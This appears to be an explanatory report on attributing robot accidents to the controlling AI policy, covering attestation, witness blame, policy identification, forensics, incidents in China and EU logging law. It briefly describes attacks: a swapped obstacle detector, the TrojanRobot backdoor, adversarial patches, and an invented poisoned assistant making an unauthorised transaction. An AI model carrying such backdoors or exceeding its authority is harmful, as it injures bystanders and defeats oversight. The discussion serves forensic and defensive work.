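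*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer much closer to what a robot carries, a small NVIDIA board with a graphics chip called the Jetson Orin Nano, though it was not connected to a robot. In the paper's example, a robot's main processor chooses among several approved models and sends one to the graphics chip. An intruder replaces the obstacle detector with another approved model that reports "no obstacle" most of the time. Both files are genuine, so a check at loading finds nothing wrong. The hospital has the same problem, because it has approved A, B and C, but only C should be running after 14:20:00.

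WarpGuard records which point in the main program launched each program on the graphics chip, so that the launch can be compared with a list of what is allowed at that point. In a test, it detected an attack that diverted one of these programs into code the program should never have run. Lindenmeier and colleagues did not test the swapped obstacle detector, but they argue from the design that WarpGuard would catch it. In the prototype, a person has to compare the launches with the list by hand.

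WarpGuard's hash covers the instructions that run on the graphics chip but not the weights, so two policies with the same structure and different training could have the same hash. WarpGuard also slows models down. Its lighter setting made eight image-processing models 1.9 to 6.9 times slower, which would reduce a policy that normally acts 30 times a second to between 4 and 16. The more detailed setting made the models 15.5 to 120 times slower. Server graphics chips now have a protected mode with built-in attestation, but the Jetson Orin lacks it.

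The software that keeps a robot balanced must also run on time, because a correct command can do harm if it comes too late. Surve and colleagues describe an experiment on ROBOTIS OP3, a small research humanoid that updates its balance 1,000 times a second. Other work on the same processor caused delays of millionths of a second, which made the robot miss deadlines and fall. Attestation also uses the processor, so a badly timed check could itself cause an accident.

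Research on this kind of software includes ARI (Attestation of Real-time Mission Execution Integrity, 2023), which Nikou and colleagues cite for the argument that autonomous machines need attestation that is timely as well as correct. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) covers proofs of execution on devices with deadlines. Small sets of numbers are easier to protect than large models. Surve and colleagues describe DO-RA, a method that checks the settings of a machine's position-estimating software on every cycle and triggers a failsafe if they have changed. A robot could plausibly protect its balance settings this way, but 14 GB of weights would be far too much to check on every cycle.

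### Models that run in the cloud

The hospital has no copy of agent B's weights, but it can still prove what its robot sent and received. The robot's log can contain each request, each answer and their times, and attestation can show that unaltered software recorded them. Only the provider can produce evidence of which weights generated each answer.

Servers already have most of the tools for this. Schambach and colleagues ran a language model on an NVIDIA H200 graphics chip and an Intel processor, both in a protected mode that shields data from the cloud company. Attesting the graphics chip takes four steps:

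1. Software on the protected part of the server sends the chip a nonce.
2. The chip returns a report on its own state with the nonce. It signs the report with a key created at start-up, which a second key built into the chip certifies.
3. The verifier checks that the certificates are genuine and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked them.
4. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that version of the firmware and driver, and compares them with the report.

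A match shows that the chip is genuine and in the expected state, but it doesn't identify the model. Schambach and colleagues warn that a cloud administrator may be able to get inside the protected part of the server, so they add a separate check that hashes the application.

Attesting the processor and graphics chip took 1.16 seconds on average, and the application check added about 0.01 seconds. These times leave out some of the work. The processor was a pre-production model whose signature Intel's standard software could not verify, so the team skipped that step. They also skipped any measurements from the graphics chip that the verifier didn't recognise. The verifier for the two chips ran on the same machine, so checking them involved no network delay.

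Running in protected mode added more delay than the attestation. It lengthened the time between tokens by 35% to 74%, and the overhead on throughput was 35% to 63%. The overhead was highest when the server handled few requests at once, because it has to encrypt all data passing between the processor and the graphics chip. A 1.2-second delay at the start hardly matters for a receptionist that works from noon to two, but visitors might notice if it spoke more slowly.

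*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that lets regulators examine how an AI agent behaves without seeing the company's model. The server ties its signed evidence to the model's weights by including a hash of them, and several regulators can check the evidence independently. In tests using Intel's protected mode and an NVIDIA H100, the attestations added less than 1% to the running time. A commercial provider could offer a hospital the same proof by publishing a hash for each version of its model.

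The proof would also have to show that the attested server produced the answers. Otherwise a provider could attest one server and send answers from another running a cheaper model. The provider could include a hash of the request and answer in the signed evidence, as Sokolov did with his outcome. It would be quicker to create a key inside the attested server at the start of the session and sign every answer with it.

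Even then, the provider could prove only part of what made up agent B. Investigators would also need the hospital's instructions and any instructions or filters the provider adds. The provider also has to create its evidence during the session, because if the hospital asks a week after the accident, the provider can prove only what the server is running by then.

### What a valid quote leaves open

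Even if every check succeeds and the quote for lease 44 matches C's manifest, C may still be dangerous. Surve and colleagues describe TrojanRobot, an experiment in which researchers hid a backdoor in a model that controlled a robot arm. The arm worked normally until a particular everyday object came into view, then made movements the attacker had chosen. If a developer unknowingly published the hash of such a model as the reference value, every robot that loaded it would pass attestation. Harmless-looking behaviour in the past also does not guarantee that a model is safe. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that the same weights can respond differently to the same input.

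The model's inputs may also be false. Kiri and colleagues' proof covers the code that reads the camera, which stops other software from substituting an image before it reaches the model. But someone can still alter the scene itself. Surve and colleagues cite experiments in which printed patches hid people from an object detector, and others in which attackers made moving pedestrians disappear from the readings of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. If a robot deceived in this way hit someone, the evidence of which software it was running would still be valid.

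The verifier also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which certified the key that signed the quote. Sokolov accepts that attestation changes who must be trusted but doesn't remove the need for trust. If the manufacturer lost control of its certifying key, or sold a chip with a flaw that exposed private keys, a forger could produce quotes that pass every check. Physical tampering is another risk, which both KNOX and VECODI exclude from their security claims. That exclusion may be reasonable for a server in a locked building, but a hospital robot spends its day in corridors where anyone can touch it. The hospital, which may have to pay for the visitor's injury, can also open the robot's case in private.

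## Finding the responsible agent when records are incomplete

If a robot has no control leases or attestation, or if someone has erased its log, investigators have to rely on weaker evidence such as witnesses, video and booking sheets. They may also have copies of the policies that could have been controlling the robot. Witnesses can often describe well what the robot did, but they are much less reliable about which agent was controlling it.

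### Whom witnesses blame

In *Re-embodiment and co-embodiment* (Luria, Reig and colleagues, 2019), participants interacted with agents that stayed in one body, moved to another (re-embodiment) or shared a body with another agent (co-embodiment). Participants were comfortable with agents that changed bodies and found the service smoother, but had concerns when a task required expertise or concentration. People who accept that a persona can move between bodies may also assume that a familiar voice belongs to an agent they know.

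People can trust a robot's body and its persona to different degrees, according to a theory that Williams, Ayers and colleagues (2021) supported with an online study of 210 people. The theory predicts that this gap can widen when people see a robot do something blameworthy. A regular visitor to the hospital might therefore insist that the friendly receptionist would never hit anyone and that the machine must have malfunctioned. Such a statement reflects the visitor's trust in the receptionist and is not evidence of what moved the arm.

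The most direct evidence on blame comes from Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet My Sidekick!*. They used a wheeled robot with a camera for a head and one arm with a gripper, and presented it in three ways:

- Twelve participants met a single agent, called Ping.
- Another twelve met two agents, Ping and Pong, who shared the whole robot. Both voices came from a speaker in its head, and each agent said "we".
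- For the last twelve, Ping had the head and wheels, and Pong had the arm and gripper. Pong's voice came from a $10 speaker on the wrist.

Pong's voice was a slightly higher-pitched version of Ping's. In the first task, participants copied data into a form while the robot encouraged them. The robot made planned mistakes in the other two. While sorting blocks into bins, it failed to pick up one block and dropped another off the table. While arranging blocks in a pattern with the participant, it swept all of them off the table. The participants then said who was to blame:

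| How the robot was presented | Sorting | Arranging |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | All 12 blamed Ping | All 12 blamed Ping |
| Two agents sharing the robot | 8 blamed both | 7 blamed both, 3 Pong, 1 Ping, 1 neither |
| Two agents, each with its own parts | 8 blamed Pong | 7 blamed Pong, 4 both, 1 Ping |

For sorting, the two groups that met two agents gave significantly different answers (p = 0.04). If the presentation made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time. For arranging, the difference was not significant (p = 0.29). Moore and colleagues think this is because the sweep required both the gripper and the turning base, so it may have looked like a joint mistake.

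The same scripted system ran the robot throughout, and a hidden experimenter triggered some of its actions. Ping and Pong were only names, voices and small idle movements. Only one of the 24 people who met two agents chose "neither" for the arranging mistake, though it was arguably the right answer. Participants therefore assigned blame based on the names, voices and apparent division of the body, not the software. Four participants also seem to have mixed up Ping and Pong, whose names the researchers admit were too similar.

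The study is small. Moore and colleagues recruited 45 people and excluded nine because of robot failures or survey errors. The remaining 36 were about 23 years old on average and familiar with computers, and the mistakes they saw were harmless. Someone a robot has just injured may reason differently.

Still, Moore and colleagues suggest that designers give the tasks most likely to fail to a small, specialised persona, so that users keep trusting the rest of the system. This should worry investigators, because a company could use the same design to shift blame after an injury. If the hospital's robot had a separate voice called "Arm", visitors might blame Arm for a fault in the maker's balance software.

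Witnesses' judgements also depend on how autonomous they think the robot is. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) reviews a study in which participants blamed a robot portrayed as non-autonomous about as much as they blamed the environment. They blamed a robot portrayed as autonomous almost as much as they blamed a human partner. Another study in the review found that people assigned more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency, so the direction of the effect is not settled. The review also describes hindsight bias, in which people who know how an event ended overestimate how predictable it was.

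Interviewers should ask the hospital visitor what the robot did before mentioning which agents were on the schedule. The visitor may remember whether the arm was already moving when the robot came forward, and investigators can compare that account with video. The robot's voice is weaker evidence, because policy C might run on a robot that still has the receptionist's voice.

### Identifying a policy from its movements

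Investigators who have copies of the candidate policies can compare each one with what the robot did. Identifying a driver from sensor data means learning a style from past trips, but investigators can run a policy again on the same inputs. The comparison has four steps:

1. Collect the sensor data and instructions that the robot recorded before the accident.
2. Feed them to each candidate policy.
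3. Calculate how probable each candidate makes the movement that the robot actually made at each step.
4. Multiply these probabilities over all the steps, and combine the result with other evidence, such as the schedule.

As a formula:

P(i | data) ∝ P(i) × ∏ₜ Pᵢ(actionₜ | observationₜ)

P(i) is the probability, before the comparison, that candidate i was in control. The product covers every time step t. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be scaled to add up to 1.

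Investigators can test the candidate agents without moving a robot. They give each candidate the recorded observation at every step, even if it would have moved differently at the previous one. Some policies produce a movement without calculating its probability. Investigators can run such a policy many times on the same input and count how often its movement is close to the recorded one.

Small differences add up quickly. Suppose that either policy A or policy C was in control, and that it was in fact C. On average, C makes each recorded movement about 5% more probable than A does. That is a difference of 0.05 nats, the unit for the natural logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Over 100 independent steps, the difference grows to 5 nats:

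e^(100 × 0.05) = e⁵ ≈ 148

The movements therefore typically favour C by about 150 to 1. At 30 actions a second, 100 steps take just over three seconds. If the schedule had made A ten times as likely as C, the combined odds would still be about 15 to 1 for C, or a probability of 94%.

This result can vary widely by chance. Suppose the movements under each policy follow bell curves of the same shape, with slightly different averages. About two-thirds of recordings would then give odds between 6 to 1 and 3,500 to 1 in favour of C, and about 6% would favour A, the wrong policy.

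### Why the real odds are often lower

Consecutive movements are rarely independent. A policy that plans ten movements at a time makes only ten decisions in 100 steps. If the other 90 movements add no information, the total evidence falls from 5 nats to 0.5, and the odds fall from about 150:1 to about 1.65:1. Investigators can avoid overstating the evidence by calculating the probability of each planned chunk of movements as a whole, given everything before it.

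Two versions of the same policy may also be nearly identical. If a developer retrains C slightly and the average difference is 0.001 nats per step, reaching 5 nats would take 5,000 independent steps, or almost three minutes at 30 steps a second. Some versions differ only in rare situations. If Monday's and Tuesday's receptionists behaved identically until a visitor asked for directions, an investigator couldn't tell them apart from an hour of other movements.

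Safety software can also hide the difference. Suppose C asks the elbow to turn at 60 degrees a second, A would have asked for 80, and the safety software cuts either request to 25, so the sensor measures 25 in both cases. Someone who compared that measurement with C's output might wrongly rule C out, because C almost never asks for 25. If the log contains the requested speed, investigators should use that. Otherwise they can pass each candidate's output through a copy of the safety software, but this can't distinguish two candidates whose requests both exceed the limit.

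Missing sensor data are harder to replace. A ceiling security camera records the scene from a different angle than the robot's camera, and a policy may respond differently to that view. The video also lacks the policy's instructions and internal state. Investigators could reconstruct the robot's view on a computer, but they would have to guess at details that may have affected the robot's movement.

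Even complete inputs may not be enough if the model runs in the cloud, because the provider may have updated it since the accident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) warn in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that an outside investigator usually can't verify that the model under examination is the one that caused the harm.

The formula also divides 100% of the probability among the candidates on the list, even if the real controller isn't one of them. In the driver study by Enev and colleagues, the votes spread out when the researchers left out the real driver. The probability may not spread out here, because multiplying many probabilities can give one wrong candidate enormous odds over another. Investigators should check whether the recorded movements are about as probable for the leading candidate as movements it is known to have made. Nobody can run a copy of the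 remote human, but her earlier sessions could provide a sample of her style, as past trips do for a driver.

A court would want to know how often this method gives the wrong answer, and tests on drivers can't show that for robot policies. Investigators could measure the error rate by running the hospital's policies on the same type of robot and asking someone to identify the policy behind each recording without being told the answer. Some recordings should come from a policy that isn't on the list.

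### What to save first

None of these comparisons is possible if the inputs have disappeared. Investigators of ordinary computers usually collect the shortest-lived evidence first, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun have drawn up a similar order for AI systems. Applied to the hospital robot, it would look like this:

| Order | Evidence | Example from the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the AI chip | C's internal state at the moment of the blow |
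| 2 | The complete input to the model | The images and instructions that C received |
| 3 | Messages in transit | Commands from the remote operator's computer |
| 4 | The main computer's working memory | Movements that the robot had not finished |
| 5 | Logs | Handovers and motor commands |
| 6 | Documents that the model looks things up in | The list of wards and visiting hours |
| 7 | Records of the agent's actions, and its memory | B's notes on regular visitors |
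| 8 | Weights | The file containing C |
| 9 | Training data and history | The recordings that C's developer used |

The first three usually survive only if something was already recording them. Turning the robot off erases its working memory, so once everyone is safe, staff should keep its computers running if they can, with the motors disabled. They should also block software updates and stop the robot from overwriting its log.

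The hospital should contact B's provider on the same day. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend asking for a provider's evidence early, before further updates. They note that weights and training data last longest and often explain the most, but usually stay with the company that made the model. As a result, the party that first notices the harm is left with evidence that disappears quickly.

### What each kind of access allows

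Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise their process around what investigators can reach:

- White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the process that produced the model. Investigators can compare the weights with a known good copy, look for backdoors and trace behaviour to training examples. This supports the strongest claims about causes, although the methods are often approximate for large models, and the paper treats their results as indications rather than proof.
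- Grey-box access includes the logs, instructions and records of actions, but not the weights. Investigators can reconstruct the order of events and rerun the parts they have. They can usually explain part of what happened.
- Black-box access covers only what goes into the system and what comes out. Investigators can test how the system behaves or build a substitute model that imitates it. They can describe harmful behaviour but can rarely establish its cause.

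The paper illustrates this with an invented AI assistant that steers a financial firm's clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has logs but not the model's weights. It can show that its safety checks ran as configured and that a suspicious document in the assistant's files doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator reaches the weakest conclusion of the three because it has only the outputs and a version number, and the provider has already updated the model.

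This ranking makes sense for explaining why a model behaved as it did, but is less useful for finding out which controller moved an arm. C's developer could have all of C's weights and training data and still not know whether C was in control at 14:20:03, which a hospital could learn from a good command log alone.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their process as a first scaffold and have not yet evaluated it on a set of real investigations. Experiments with robots could help test it. *What could possibly go wrong?* (2020) proposed experiments to find out what an ethical black box would need to record to be useful in robot accident investigations. Researchers could stage the hospital accident with a dummy, so that they know the true cause, and then run a mock investigation. One team would get the full log, another the video and the booking sheet, and a third the video and C's weights.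 The teams' answers would show how much each record helped and whether any record led a team to blame the wrong controller.

### The hospital accident with full records

Suppose the hospital robot had all the logging and attestation described so far, and the accident happened in the version with the unfinished reach. Investigators could resolve it in five steps:

1. They check the signed quote for lease 44. It contains manifest b83e, so the robot had loaded the published version of policy C.
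2. They look up the arm's commands at 14:20:03. These carry lease 43, which belonged to the remote operator. Her company's signed receipts list the same reach, starting at 14:19:58.5.
3. They look up the commands that moved the robot forward from 14:20:00.8. These carry lease 44, so they came from C.
4. They check the other controllers. The log contains no commands from A or B after their sessions ended, not even refused ones. The safety software left the requested speeds unchanged, and the balance corrections were too small to matter.
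5. They work out from the distances that the arm would have missed if either movement had not happened.

The finding is that the remote operator and C together caused the blow. The handover software also contributed, because it let C start before the arm had finished moving.

This still doesn't explain why C moved forward with the arm stretched out. Investigators with C's weights could run C on the recorded camera images many times. If C nearly always moved forward with the visitor in plain view, they should look at its training. If the arm blocked the camera's view of the visitor, they should ask why the handover software allowed C to start with the arm in that position.

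### The same accident with only video and a booking sheet

Now suppose the robot has overwritten its log. The hospital has video from a ceiling camera and a booking sheet that lists the remote operator until 14:20 and C afterwards.

According to the camera's clock, the arm starts to reach at 14:19:58.5, the robot moves forward at 14:20:00.8, and the blow comes at 14:20:03.0. All three times come from the same clock, so investigators can rely on the order and the intervals even if the clock is wrong. They can't safely compare these times with the booking sheet. Several explanations fit:

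| Explanation | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| The operator moved the arm and C moved the robot forward | The handover came between the two movements |
| The operator did both | The handover was at least 0.8 seconds late, or the camera's clock was that much fast |
| C did both | The handover was at least 1.5 seconds early, or the camera's clock was that much slow |
| B made one or both movements | B's session had never properly ended |
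| The built-in software moved the robot | It made a large correction for balance, or had a fault |

A timing error of a second or two is enough to change who gets the blame. The booking sheet can't settle the question because it shows only which agent was scheduled to control the robot.

Records outside the robot may narrow the list. The operator's company may have logged the end of her session, and the hospital's wireless network may have logged when her computer disconnected. B's provider may have a record of the last request from the robot. If nobody has reset the camera's clock since the accident, investigators can check it against a reliable one.

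They can also run C on an identical robot in the same corridor, with a dummy in the visitor's place. If C never stretches out an arm in 200 cleaning runs, C is less likely to have started the reach. But the test can't exactly reproduce what C's camera saw or how the operator left the robot positioned, so it wouldn't rule C out.

Without those outside records, investigators could reasonably report that the operator probably started the reach and that C may have moved the robot forward, but they couldn't exclude B or the built-in software. They would be guessing if they named C alone because the sheet lists it after 14:20.

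### The kick in Urumqi

The public evidence about one real accident is about as limited. On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot in a blue clown wig was performing martial arts at an amusement park in the botanical garden in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region, when it made a spinning kick and hit a boy in the stomach. According to NDTV, Shanghai Daily reported that he was not seriously hurt and that his mother complained that the staff were slow. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (中国新闻周刊, 2026) reports that many children were watching from close up with no solid barrier in front of them.

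The video leaves little doubt that the robot kicked the child, but the robot's model is less certain. NDTV calls it a Unitree G1, while The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026) says only that people believe it was one, and the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, lists it as a likely G1.

The evidence about who or what was in control is weaker still:

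- The boy's parents complained that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous, according to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026). RT is a Russian state outlet, and its article doesn't explain how the parents knew or where it got their statement.
- Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, cites the South Korean news agency Yonhap and describes such events as shows of programmed moves. This is a statement about robot shows in general, not about the software on this robot.
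- The Blaze thought that someone was probably controlling the robot, because it backed away slowly after the kick. A stored routine could also include a step backwards.

The parents and Lim may both be right. A staff member could have pressed a button on a remote control to start a stored kick while the built-in software kept the robot balanced. The manager of another amusement park told 中国新闻周刊 that operators use a remote control and beginners learn it very easily. If that happened here, the cause of the kick could have been a badly timed button press, a routine that took the robot too close to the crowd, or a balance correction that moved it off its planned path. Something like the last two may have happened in Chengdu in February 2026, when a humanoid left its preset path during a show and knocked over an elderly spectator.

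According to the AI Incident Database, the exact cause in Urumqi was not established. To establish it, investigators would need to know which buttons the operator pressed and when, which routine the robot started, and how far it had moved from its starting point. The video could help them work out the distance, but not which buttons the operator pressed.

A G1 can also kick while copying a person's movements. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) reports that one kicked an engineer this way during a test in December 2025. Identifying the robot as a G1 therefore reveals very little about what was controlling it.

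Video can also mislead people about whether an accident happened. In the summer of 2026, a clip seemed to show a Unitree robot out of control and hitting people in China. An Indonesian marketing team admitted staging it, according to 新黄河's *宇树机器人在中国“失控打人”？* (2026). The robot was a Unitree G1 running a system from Poland, and its persona was an internet celebrity called Joko. Viewers who recognised the body and blamed Unitree were wrong about the event and knew nothing about the software.

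Investigators have better evidence about an earlier accident in Xiangyang, another Chinese city. On 12 November 2025 a robot at the science museum kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth. 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026) gives her mother's description of the museum's security video, in which a staff member controlled the robot as it approached the children. It took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun while the girl stood still. A museum official said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. The contractor that employed him told 中国新闻周刊 that the robot was made by Unitree.

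Here the video and the official's statement both point to a human operator. The museum has an interest in that explanation, because the operator worked for the contractor. But the contractor didn't dispute it, and referred questions about the cause back to the museum. It remains unclear whether the operator started the kick by mistake, or on purpose after bringing the robot too close. The robot's operating log might show which. The girl's family has asked several times for the log, the operator's training records and an investigation report. More than nine months after the accident, her mother said that nobody had produced any of them.

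## Which records the law requires and who may see them

If a robot kicked a child in the European Union, as one did in Xiangyang, the family could soon expect at least some records to exist, but they would have no automatic right to see them. Under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, new machines sold in the EU from 20 January 2027 must log certain changes to their software. The requirements are aimed at manufacturers, importers and others who sell machines, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. A hospital that only uses a robot is therefore not their main target.

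### What the Machinery Regulation covers

A robot that lacks only the software for a job its maker foresaw still counts as machinery, so a maker can't avoid the rules by selling the robot without that software. The European Union's machinery rules exclude household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under its rules for electrical or radio equipment. The maker of a home humanoid might claim this exclusion, but it's unclear whether the claim would succeed. The machinery rules also exclude equipment specific to amusement parks, but a general-purpose humanoid hired to perform in one probably doesn't qualify for that exclusion.

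Annex III of the regulation contains three recording duties:

- Under section 1.1.9, the machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, whether or not the person making them had permission.
- Under section 1.2.1, it must log these interventions and each version of safety software uploaded after the sale. The log must cover the five years after the upload.
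- Section 1.2.1 has a further duty for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that work with varying levels of autonomy. They must record data on the safety-related decisions of their safety software and keep it for one year.

Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* stresses to Spanish manufacturers that the required records include authorised changes. This is useful for attribution because a hospital that downloads a new skill is normally authorised to do so, and a record of only unauthorised changes would omit the download.

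Under both duties in section 1.2.1, the records may be used "exclusively" to show that the machine meets Annex III, when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

Section 1.1.9 is less clear about how much software it covers. The sentence about changes refers to "the software", which could mean everything installed or only what the machine needs to operate safely. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft standard from the European body for electrical standards, uses the narrower reading. It would require makers to log changes only to safety settings, two kinds of safety-related program, operator-screen settings that could create a hazard, and software that displays safety instructions. If the EU formally cites the finished standard, it will presume that makers who follow the standard comply, so the narrower reading would probably become normal practice.

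At a minimum, the draft requires each entry to include the type of intervention and some way to put events in order, such as a timestamp or a counter. A version number or a simple checksum is enough to identify the software, and the entry doesn't have to name whoever made the change. The draft has stricter rules for protecting safety functions exposed to the internet. At its highest security level, the machine must check its safety software cryptographically at start-up and periodically while it runs.

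### Would a swapped cleaning policy be logged?

If the hospital robot went on sale after 20 January 2027 and the hospital replaces policy C with a newer version, whether the robot must log the change depends on whether C performs a safety function. The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Wiping a table doesn't fit this definition, even though C moves an arm that can hurt people. If the maker relies on its own built-in software to limit force and stop the robot near people, C probably performs no safety function.

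The answer changes if C also detects people and the maker relies on it to do so. CENELEC refers to software that the maker relies on in its risk assessment to reduce risk. The same cleaning policy could therefore have a different legal status on two robots, depending on what each maker wrote in its assessment.

| Event on the hospital robot | Must the robot record it? |
|---|---|
| The maker updates the software that limits the arm's speed | Yes, for five years |
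| The hospital raises the limit in the safety settings | Yes, for five years |
| The hospital installs a version of C that only cleans | Probably not |
| It installs a version of C whose detection of people the maker relies on | Yes, for five years |
| Someone tells agent B to take visitors by the arm | Probably not |
| Control passes from the remote operator to C at 14:20:00 | No |
| The safety software fails to stop the arm at 14:20:03 | Its decision data, for one year, if the robot counts as self-evolving |

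The handover is the most serious omission. The regulation has a rule close to a control lease. If a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for stop controls. But the rule doesn't require a record of which position was in use.

The last row is uncertain because C's weights stay fixed after training, so a maker could argue that its policy doesn't evolve. Official guidance hasn't settled this. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a consultancy page, reports that an expert group endorsed chapters on software changes and three other topics on 5 November 2026. The drafters had still not agreed on the text about AI safety functions, and the official guide won't be legally binding.

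The Machinery Regulation gives the injured visitor no right to a copy of the log. She could complain to the national authority, which could request the log to check the robot. A court might order disclosure under the Product Liability Directive, although the maker could argue that the word "exclusively" in the regulation rules this out.

She can also use Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to ask the hospital for personal data about her, including any video in which she is recognisable. The hospital might have to blur other people in the video. She would have a weaker claim to lease numbers and motor commands, because they mainly describe the robot.

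### The AI Act's logs and their new dates

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes a broader logging duty. Article 12 requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help identify dangerous situations. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. These logs would cover what an agent did as well as when someone updated it, though Article 12 doesn't mention handovers or motor commands.

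For most robots, these duties no longer apply directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that this should spare makers from assessing the same component under two laws, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

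The list of requirements to carry over includes Articles 12 and 19 but omits Article 26. The maker will therefore have to keep the logs it controls, but nothing on the list obliges the hospital to keep those stored on its own robot. The Commission could reduce this gap by requiring that the robot be designed to retain them automatically. The list also includes Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents. Until they have told the authorities, providers may not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

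Even then, policy C may not count as high-risk. A product's AI is high-risk only if it is a safety component, or is itself the product, and if the law requires an outside body to assess that product. For machinery, the law requires outside assessment mainly for learning systems that perform safety functions. The European Union has also narrowed what counts as a safety function, and now excludes AI meant solely for automation or convenience. C's developer would argue that this exclusion covers a cleaning policy. The definition of a safety component still includes parts whose malfunction endangers people, so it covers a policy that can swing an arm into someone, but C would be high-risk only if the law also required outside assessment.

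An agent can become high-risk through its use instead. If B reads visitors' emotions or decides which emergency patients should be seen first, the AI Act's own logging duties apply to it. The current dates are as follows:

| What the robot or agent is | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with a high-risk use, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| A robot that is a high-risk medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
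| Machinery with high-risk AI | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |

Systems already on the market are largely exempt from the AI Act's duties until their design changes significantly. If one unit of a model went on sale lawfully before the deadline, later units of the same model are covered by the exemption too. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include the receptionist in a public hospital, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

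### What the Data Act gives the owner

The hospital has better access to the records than the visitor. Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let the user of a connected product, who can be its owner or someone renting it, request the data it generates. The company that holds the data must provide whatever is readily available, free of charge and in the same quality as its own copy. Software connected later to add a function can count as a related service, so the duty may extend to the developer of C.

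The hospital could therefore request the arm's sensor readings from the maker and have them sent directly to an independent laboratory. Products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must also give users direct access to their data where this is relevant and technically feasible. But the Data Act doesn't require a robot to record anything for later investigators, so if the maker never stored the lease number with each command, the hospital can't obtain it this way. The access rules also generally exempt products made by small companies, which may include some robot startups.

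The visitor is not a user under the Data Act, because she neither owned nor rented the robot. She would have to persuade the hospital to request the data and share it with her, although she may be about to sue the hospital.

### The United States and China

At the end of 2025, no US federal law required a general-purpose robot to carry a recorder or to log which software controlled it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety, had no standard specific to robots. Its general rules require many employers to keep records of work injuries for five years, but those records don't cover injuries to non-workers, such as hospital visitors. Makers of consumer products must report serious safety defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, but they don't have to build in a recorder.

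State law adds little. Virginia, for example, requires sidewalk delivery robots to carry an identification number and a means of identifying their operator. An injured pedestrian could use these to identify the operator, but not to find out which policy was controlling the robot.

American court procedure gives an injured person more help. Once she sues, she can demand relevant records from the other side, which must preserve them from the time it should expect a lawsuit. If it loses electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and they can't be replaced, a federal judge can impose penalties. The duty to preserve covers only records that exist, so it doesn't help her much if the company recorded very little.

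China has a mandatory recorder standard for automated cars, but at the end of 2025 it had no national equivalent for humanoid robots. Whether the robot in Xiangyang had a useful operating log therefore depended largely on its maker and operator. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Those logs might show when a cloud agent was connected to a robot, but they needn't contain the agent's commands.

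China's industry ministry set up a committee on humanoid standards in late 2025, and an identity code for every robot would be an obvious standard for it to set. After the kick in Urumqi, such a code could have settled whether the robot was a Unitree G1. But like a car's number plate, it would have identified only the body, not the agent controlling it.

### Bystanders, trade secrets and blame

The strongest objection to recording is that it captures people who never agreed to it. A hospital robot passes patients in gowns, and a home robot may see children or help someone in the bathroom. The GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for a purpose and gives health data extra protection. It would be hard to justify keeping ten hours of video a day in case there is an accident.

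Without video, a control log could still show investigators which agent commanded each movement, but they couldn't rerun C on the images it had received to find out why it moved the robot forward. Motor data could also reveal private details, such as what time a home robot lifts a disabled person out of bed each morning.

A robot could instead hold video briefly and save it only around handovers and accidents. If the hospital robot saved the 30 seconds before and after each of its three daily handovers, it would keep three minutes of video instead of ten hours, or 0.5%, and that would include the blow at 14:20:03. A collision or an emergency stop could trigger saving at other times. Like a car's crash recorder, though, the robot could miss a gentle impact, even one that knocked over a frail patient.

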